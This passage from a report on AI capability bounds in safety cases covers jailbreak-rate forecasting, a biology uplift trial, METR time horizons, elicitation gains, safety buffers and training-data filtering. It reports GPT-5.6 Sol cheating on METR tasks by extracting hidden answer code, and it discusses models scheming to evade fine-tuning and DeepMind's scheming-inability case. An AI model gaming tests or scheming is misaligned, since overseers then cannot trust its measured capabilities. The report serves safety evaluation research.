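| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Testers who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen only failures, even though the best prompt out of 100,000 would work about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases,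 compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that experiment, their predictions of when the best prompt would work in more than half of its attempts were correct 75 per cent of the time.

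The method relies on strong assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in testing, only in larger numbers, and that attackers do not adapt to the model, though they acknowledge that real attackers may well do so. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day.

The chemical experiments mostly measured how often a model reveals something it already knows, so they are better evidence about refusals than about the missing abilities that an inability argument relies on. For a long task such as breaking into a network, testers can usually estimate the probability of success only by running the task many times. If every run fails, they have no scores to extrapolate from and can only use the 3/n rule.

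### A trial that found no significant difference

Experiments with people raise the same problem. Their results seem reassuring when people with access to a model do no better than people without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

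The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A developer might wrongly report from this that the models gave novices no help.

The trial was too small to show that. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but far fewer people finished than they expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

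Other results pointed towards some benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It also did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. (The two intervals happen to have the same upper end.)

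Whether this supports a safety case depends on the threshold. If a developer argues that a threefold uplift would be dangerous, the pooled estimate is decent evidence that mid-2025 models gave typical novices less than that. If the threshold is a twofold uplift, the trial does not rule out that the models reached it. A developer who cites such a trial should therefore report the upper end of the interval and compare it with a threshold chosen in advance.

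The interval covers only statistical error. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilful users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly for models with specialised tools. But the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so a novice working alone might well make less progress.

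### When the test runs out of hard tasks

All of this assumes that the model fails. As models improve, testers increasingly find that a model passes even the hardest tasks in a test, so the test sets no upper bound on its capabilities.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. To find it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer.

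Even a model that failed all 31 tasks could, by the zero-success formula, have a success rate of up to 9 per cent on tasks like them. Once a model solves several, very little data remains to fix the upper end of the curve. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave only a lower bound for that model, "at least 16 hours".

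In June, a report by METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol showed a different way for a measurement to come apart. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
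|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when comparing models. In a safety case, doing so could make the bound too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes would credit the model with skills it never showed, though stealing hidden source code is itself a skill that an attacker could use. Excluding the runs leaves no data for several informative long tasks.

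METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend put the model close to other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but METR drew its upper bound from evidence outside its own test. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

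Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. In March, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the recorded task lengths might have inflated the leading models' time horizons. Correcting for this noise could lower the horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

Even an accurate 50 per cent horizon is a slightly different limit from the one a safety case has to establish. An attacker who can retry many times may need a success rate of only 1 per cent, and a model can reach that rate on longer tasks than those it completes half the time. To find this limit, testers would need longer tasks and many more runs of each, because six failures in six runs of a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39 per cent.

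Tests of hacking have a ceiling too. AISI uses a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. As long as every model gets stuck somewhere, the number of steps a model completes shows how far it can get and how far it falls short. The number of complete runs is much less informative at this stage. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently and with no chance to recover from mistakes, will finish only 3.4 per cent of its attempts, so ten attempts will all fail about 70 per cent of the time. Once models finish, AISI can still compare how often or how cheaply they do it, but the network no longer shows where their abilities end.

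The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. METR did so in November 2026, when it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and others call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a claim by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

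If that second-hand figure is right, the longer tasks have restored some of METR's ability to measure capabilities, at least for software. Tasks that require judgement are harder to use in a safety case because a person has to decide whether each answer is good, so testers can run far fewer trials. A result of "none useful" also needs the same calculation as any other result of zero successes.

### Doubts along a chain of claims

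A statistical bound supports only one claim in a safety case. A developer may be 95 per cent confident that a model solves fewer than 1 per cent of a set of exercises, but much less sure that the exercises resemble real attacks.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability of harm stated in a claim from how much confidence to place in the argument for that claim. They compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, that 95 per cent describes how far to trust the forecaster. It would still be needed if the forecast itself contained a probability.

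They put numbers on that confidence by applying Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. The developer first checks that the argument is logically sound, then looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. For each claim C at the bottom of the argument, experts estimate P(C|E), the probability that C is true given the evidence E. They can compare this with P(C), their estimate without the evidence. If experts were 90 per cent sure before the tests that a model could not hack a power grid, and 92 per cent sure afterwards, the tests added very little confidence, even though the final figure is high.

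The worked example concerns novel attacks. The developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and rests this on three narrower claims, to which Barrett and colleagues give illustrative probabilities:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day (0.6);
- the developer revises the safety case within five more days (0.9);
- the developer takes the model offline within one day after that (0.8).

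If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43 per cent. Including the side-claims, such as the claim that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown resembles a real one, lowers this to about 20 per cent. A more cautious method subtracts every doubt from 1, without assuming independence. This gives 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 30 per cent, for the three claims alone, and zero with the side-claims included.

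Overall confidence falls as an argument relies on more claims. Twenty independent claims, each with 95 per cent confidence, give 36 per cent overall. This penalises developers who write down more of a safety case's assumptions, even though doing so improves the argument. One remedy is to support the same claim with separate lines of evidence. If two arguments each deserve 80 per cent confidence and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 4 per cent. But two sets of exercises run by the same team with the same scaffold are likely to share mistakes.

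The individual probabilities are also questionable. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel gave a 71 per cent probability to the defeater that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19 per cent to the defeater that a model might scheme and so evade fine-tuning. Repeating the exercise gave consistent answers. However, copies of one model probably share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

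Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons. In the worked example, the comparison is more informative than the total because it shows that better monitoring would help more than faster paperwork.

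### Strict guarantees and probable ranges

Failed test runs cannot provide a strict guarantee that a model will never do a certain task, whatever elicitation methods people invent. No existing theory of language models can provide one either.

The other is a forecast given as a range. The developer might estimate what an attacker with $1 million could get out of the model within two years, and agree in advance to treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the range crosses a threshold. Uncertainty then counts against releasing the model, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

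METR reasoned in roughly this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. The exact figure hardly matters for such a judgement if even six hours, just above the top of the range, would be acceptable. The same approach gives no reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the upper end of its range, with the cheating runs left out, is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

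Another advantage of ranges is that others can check them. If a developer publishes 20 upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, about one should turn out too low. If later testers exceed five of them, the developer has been overconfident and should raise the rest. This record would have to come mainly from ordinary test scores, because it would be unacceptable to wait for catastrophes to check the forecasts.

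Forecasters still have to assume that future improvements in elicitation will resemble past ones. A forecaster who had seen scaffolds add only a few percentage points would probably not have allowed for the jump that Naptime produced in GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score.

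## How long a capability bound stays valid

The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without changing the model's weights, so a capability bound can fail even when the model stays the same. A bound can also fail when the developer trains a stronger model but still relies on tests of the old one. To know how long a bound will last, a developer has to estimate how fast both kinds of change happen and how soon anyone would notice.

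### Changes to a released model

After a model is released, people keep finding ways to get more out of it, such as giving it new tools, writing better scaffolds, fine-tuning it on new data, or paying for more computation on each answer. The model may also learn during use, from documents in its prompt or notes it has saved. In the formula for the power-grid claim, s(d, e, t) < c(d), all of these raise the model's score s, even if its developer has done nothing since the tests. A different, stronger model has its own scores and needs a new claim.

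A stronger model can also improve an older one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses Orca, a small model that researchers fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although training ChatGPT had taken about ten times as much computing power. A company that publishes a small model should therefore consider how much training on later models' outputs could improve it.

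The danger level c(d) can fall as well. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the non-AI parts of a route to harm may become easier. If a supplier began selling a ready-made version of something novices had always failed to make in the laboratory, a model that could help only with the remaining steps might become dangerous even though its capabilities had not changed.

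### Enhancements measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues reviewed the enhancements known in 2023, which they sorted into tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Tests score models on different scales, so they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the compute used in training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a plain model needs compute C′ to reach that score, then

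compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one example, researchers trained a "verifier" to estimate whether a solution to a mathematical word problem was correct. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It did better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

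Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1 per cent would be $500,000. The cheapest enhancements they found cost less than 0.01 per cent, or under $5,000.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests on which their techniques did well. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics test, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates look implausibly high. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for that task. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no model can do without a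 scaffold, such as running code or browsing the web, and many of the tasks in a hacking safety case are of this kind.

A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate enhancements. Multiplying two gains of 20 would give a combined gain of 400, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that the real figure was much lower. They had too little data to check. They expected further improvements, partly because larger models often benefited more from an enhancement than smaller ones.

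The largest enhancement since then has probably been training models to reason at length before they answer. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. But training the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 per cent more compute.

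A comparison of two Claude models suggested that the reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Anyone who can set how long a model reasons can get the gain from longer thinking, but getting the gain from training requires access to the weights or a company that sells fine-tuning. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, because companies don't reveal which model they built on which, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

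Other recent figures concern the training of new models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. That figure describes how quickly somebody else could train a new model as good as today's best, but it is of little use for estimating how far an existing model can still improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which also concerns the original training, treats the gain as dependent on the amount of compute, so a factor measured on small models may be wrong for large ones. A developer who needs a factor for a dangerous capability will have to measure it on tasks close to that capability.

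### Warning signs and safety buffers

If a developer expects a model to improve after testing, it can act before the model reaches the dangerous level. The developer looks for a precursor capability, a weaker one that should appear first, and leaves a safety buffer between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. One way to build a buffer is to make the tests easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

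In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind any forecast of this kind and judge how well a developer could defend each.

| What the developer assumes | Barnett and Thiergart's judgement |
|---|---|
| The list of threats covers everything the next models could do | Perhaps defensible for misuse, though not yet; not feasible for models acting on their own |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | As difficult as for existing models |
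| A model needs the precursors before it can have the dangerous capability | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Testers bring out the precursors adequately | As difficult as for existing models |
| The gap in training compute between precursor and danger is wide enough | Nobody can robustly justify this |
| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible, if developers report honestly |
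| The forecasts are accurate | Forecasters have no track record yet |

Some capabilities seem to come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But nobody has a general method for working out the order, or the distance between one capability and the next.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a precursor capability can fail to give warning. In the first, the precursor appears before the dangerous capability, but the gap is shorter than expected and both arrive between one test and the next. In the second, the two arrive together, so there is no warning period. Suppose a model cannot find flaws in short programs or in a power station's software because it loses track of what it has read. Improving its memory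 might then give it both abilities at once.

Testing more often helps if the tests were too far apart, but not if the precursor the developer chose gives no warning. If the risk is misuse, the developer can still catch the problem by testing the finished model thoroughly before release. A forecast matters more when the model might act against its developer, because it could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has tested the finished version.

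Barnett and Thiergart set a high standard when they ask for rigorous justification. Capabilities can sometimes be forecast: Ruan and colleagues used formulas to predict stronger models' scores on many ordinary tasks from those of weaker models. But those tasks already existed, and weaker models had attempted them. A developer forecasting a dangerous capability may have neither an existing task to measure it nor results from weaker models.

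### A worked example of a buffer

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. The developer tests its newest model every six months, and expects later tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning to multiply the horizon of any model by 3. If the horizons of new models double every m months, the alarm has to sound at

alarm level = 40 / (3 × 2^(6/m)) hours

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference:

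| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 3.2 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.7 hours |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 7.4 hours |

METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and at seven months for 2019 to 2025. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June 2026. In May, AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The 40 hours and the factor of 3 in the example are invented.

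A developer who assumes a doubling time of seven months when it is actually 89 days will set the alarm threshold at 7.4 hours. A model just below that threshold passes. With later enhancements, its successors reach 40 hours after about eleven weeks, less than halfway to the next test, and about 90 hours by the time of that test.

If the doubling time is 89 days, testing every three months instead of every six would raise the alarm level from 3.2 to about 6.5 hours, so the developer could continue longer without new safeguards. Even continuous testing could not raise it above 13.3 hours (40 / 3), because the factor of 3 allows for enhancements to a model that has already passed its test and gone on sale.

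The example probably counts some improvements twice. New models score better partly because of better fine-tuning and longer reasoning, and the measured doubling times already include that progress. This makes the alarm sound too early, which is safer than too late. Another advantage of the low alarm levels is that they are well below 16 hours, above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. METR's tasks could not have reliably told a developer when a model reached 40 hours.

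Measurement error could still use up the buffer. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 was 2 hours 42 minutes, below all three alarm levels, but the upper end of its range was 5 hours 50 minutes, above two of them. The developer should compare the upper end with the alarm level, because a buffer meant for future progress cannot also cover errors in the current measurement.

In the same report, METR tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. It checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend, and compared the result with the capabilities needed for the risks it had modeled. Starting from a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, six months of growth gives 4.9 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 7.6 hours with four months and 11.2 hours with 89 days. About three months later, METR estimated roughly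 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain and concerned another company's model, so it does not refute any of the three trends, but it suggests that forecasters should prefer the faster ones.

OpenAI did not expect its bound on that model to last long either. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card says the company expected its models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future".

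A time horizon measures how a model does on METR's tasks, so it is only a stand-in for a dangerous capability. Reaching 40 hours does not in itself make a model able to attack a power grid. Someone who uses the horizon in a safety case has to argue separately that a model below 40 hours could not carry out the attack, and that the attacker's tasks become feasible at about the same rate as METR's. If hacking ability doubled faster than the general horizon, an alarm based on the general horizon would come too late.

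Developers can also correct a buffer that turns out to be too small. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company "may" test more often or move its alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The wording leaves the decision to the company, and the quoted passage gives no rate of progress that would require either change.

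### Safety cases that reopen themselves

A buffer allows for changes that the developer can forecast. When other changes make an assumption fail, the developer has to notice and revisit the argument. Feakins and colleagues complain that writers on AI safety cases have neglected this work, which in other industries continues for the whole life of a system. They cite the term "safety case shelf-ware", which the safety engineer Kelly used in 2008 for cases that nobody maintains.

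Cârlan and colleagues have proposed *dynamic safety cases*. According to Lee and colleagues, these tie a safety case's claims to live measurements, which Cârlan and colleagues call Safety Performance Indicators. When the system's state changes, a partly automated procedure helps the developer revise the argument. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a safety case template for cyber risk.

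In the earlier power grid example, a model solved 9 of 40 discovery exercises, and the threshold was 14. A suitable indicator might be the model's score with the best scaffold published so far, which the developer remeasures each month. The developer could agree in advance to reopen the argument at 12. If a new scaffold raised the score to 12, the claim would still be true, but the developer would have to explain why it would stay true, add safeguards, or withdraw the model.

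The indicators have to change early enough to trigger a revision while the claim still holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which applies the same idea to automated vehicles, says the argument should never be invalid after deployment. The paper relies mainly on data from vehicles in use, but also treats new laws, standards and safety mechanisms as reasons for revision. A carmaker can collect vehicle data on ordinary roads, whereas an AI developer watching for a rare catastrophe has to rely on less direct evidence from test scores, attempted misuse and the monitoring for novel attacks described earlier.

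Indicators also miss any change that nobody thought to measure, so some proposals add an expiry date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) bases its proposal on DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which a tool's approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. It proposes that documents on AI list the events that end their validity, a date when they expire even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible for starting a new assessment. *R-BED* (2026) proposes similar rules for permission to use an AI system, with independent checks that the monitoring works. It notes that the developer need not run every test continuously. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice.

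The hard part is deciding which changes should invalidate a capability bound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a certificate state the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model, and that it expire automatically when any of these changes materially. But the paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a gain in capability should require a new certificate. A new version number is easy to recognise, but a better prompt could spread among users without causing the certificate to expire, because it changes none of the listed conditions.

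*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that lacked such triggers. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it was not good enough at acting covertly or understanding its own situation. The company sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability and assumes that if one model stays below the threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that understanding its own situation makes a model more useful, so the company is actively developing some of the abilities that its argument requires the model to lack. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

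Reviews of this sort are slow. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on one review and completed one round of comments. If horizons double every 89 days, the newest models' horizons doubled in that time.

### Models behind an interface and released weights

A developer can act on a failed bound only while it controls the model. In the essay on elicitation, Clymer suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones and repeating the tests for each. According to Redwood Research's essay, this approach depends on the software staying secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond.

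If customers use the model through an interface, the bound has to hold only until the developer has run the next test and reacted to the result. Davidson and colleagues point out that the developer can also monitor inputs and outputs, limit how often a customer uses the model, and switch off risky features. They think this might reduce the need for large buffers. Smaller buffers are safe only if the monitoring works, and a developer who counts on monitoring is no longer relying on the model's inability alone.

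Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded, so the bound on a released model has to hold against every scaffold, data set and fine-tuning method that anyone develops while copies exist. OpenAI, for example, can retest gpt-oss with newer methods, and a bad result would help governments and security teams prepare, but OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people already have.

In the worked example, the developer of an interface model can raise the alarm level by testing more often. For released weights, only the factor for later enhancements matters, and the developer has to set it once, before the release. If the developer allows for a threefold enhancement but should have allowed for a tenfold one, a model released at 13 hours could reach 130 hours. If someone steals the weights of an interface model, its developer is in the same position without warning.

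Davidson and colleagues conclude that governments could find the companies that train the largest models by monitoring who has access to large numbers of AI chips, but that this method would miss people who improve an existing model, because they need so little compute.

### Systems that learn on their own

People have made the improvements so far, but a system may also learn by itself, and its capability bound then depends on how long it retains what it learns. A language model loses what it picked up from a document in its prompt when the conversation ends, so testers can imitate the effect by giving the model the documents an attacker would use. If the system saves notes and reads them the next day, its skills can grow from one task to the next while its weights stay fixed. If it updates its own weights, it is no longer the same model that the testers examined.

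Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system able to learn on its own has no fixed capability profile. Their argument is strongest for systems that choose what to learn. Testers might show that such a system cannot attack a power grid today, but what it could do next month depends on what it reads and practises in between. A bound would have to cover its ability to learn as well as its present skills, and a test of present skills doesn't measure that ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that AI systems that automate AI research could increase capabilities faster than human evaluators can follow.

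Periodically testing copies of deployed agents can still provide some evidence of what the agents can't do. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which keeps its own notes. Testing a new agent with no notes provides little evidence about one that has spent six months working on network security. The company could instead copy its most experienced agents, including their notes, and test the copies with its usual elicitation methods. If the copies fail by a wide margin, the company has evidence that those agents lacked the tested capability that day. It can also compare the results with last month's to see how fast the agents are learning.

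The interval between tests has to be shorter than the time an agent would need to learn enough to cross the margin. The company can estimate that time from the fastest-learning agent it has seen, with a buffer for faster ones. If an agent can learn a missing skill in an afternoon by reading a manual, no practical testing schedule is frequent enough.

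## Bounding capabilities by design and by restricted use

When tests cannot keep up with what a system can do, its developer can try to limit the system instead, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, blocking actions that look too risky, or confining the model to a setting where it can do little damage. Each limit leaves other risks open. A model that has never read about biological viruses, for example, may still be good at hacking. Restricting a model's use may make it harmless even if it knows a great deal about both, as when it can only sort invoices.

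### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model first and then try to make it forget the material, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning takes less computation because it needs no new training run, but it tends to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many experiments in which a few hundred fine-tuning steps (updates to the model's weights) or fewer undid the unlearning. The models had apparently kept the knowledge and only stopped using it.

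O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They first searched the data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of them, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then judge the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged.

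The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent on this set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never presents the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

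The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about it. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing protections added after training could resist. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

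Still, each attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the text in the original training run, and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be the shortage of good text. The documents and questions in their experiment had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to get. The bound is therefore strongest against attackers who cannot assemble such a collection, and weaker against a state whose own weapons scientists could write one.

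Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A search tool could supply the same text, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with such a tool could read it without the model's help. That argument works well for a single fact, but less well when the attacker needs to combine fifty papers and work out why an experiment failed, because a filtered model might still be able to help with that. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

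Filtering therefore bounds the facts stored in a model's weights and leaves its ability to read and reason largely intact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. If so, filtering would provide poor support for the power-grid claim. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge, and a model without it would not be a useful programming assistant. The developer could filter out the manuals for grid control equipment, but an attacker who had them could paste them into the prompt.

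The experiment was also small by current standards, and its text-only models were weak even for their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. As with any elicitation, other attacks might succeed where these failed.

### Operating domains and the BIG argument

Engineers of self-driving cars restrict autonomous driving to an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain types of road, speeds and weather, and argue that the car is safe in those conditions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why the setting matters, using the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot has to limit the force it uses on frail residents who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before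 they approach.

McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to assess a component once and reuse the result everywhere, even for an electric car motor. One manufacturer may fit a motor to each wheel and another may fit a single motor to the rear axle, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of a component that can be used in many ways.

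In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to fit both kinds of system into one structure. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.) An ethical argument at the top weighs safety against other values, such as fairness. Below it, a system argument covers the whole product and its surroundings, and rests on arguments about the AI models inside the product. The system argument has to show that the product is safe within its defined operating context and stays safe when it leaves that context. For example, a self-driving car approved for clear weather needs a safe way to stop when it meets fog.

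The developer of a narrow model can trace a known hazard to the model's training and change the training to reduce it. One of the paper's examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about the previous dose, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent. They could do this because they knew the task, the hazard and what size of change was dangerous.

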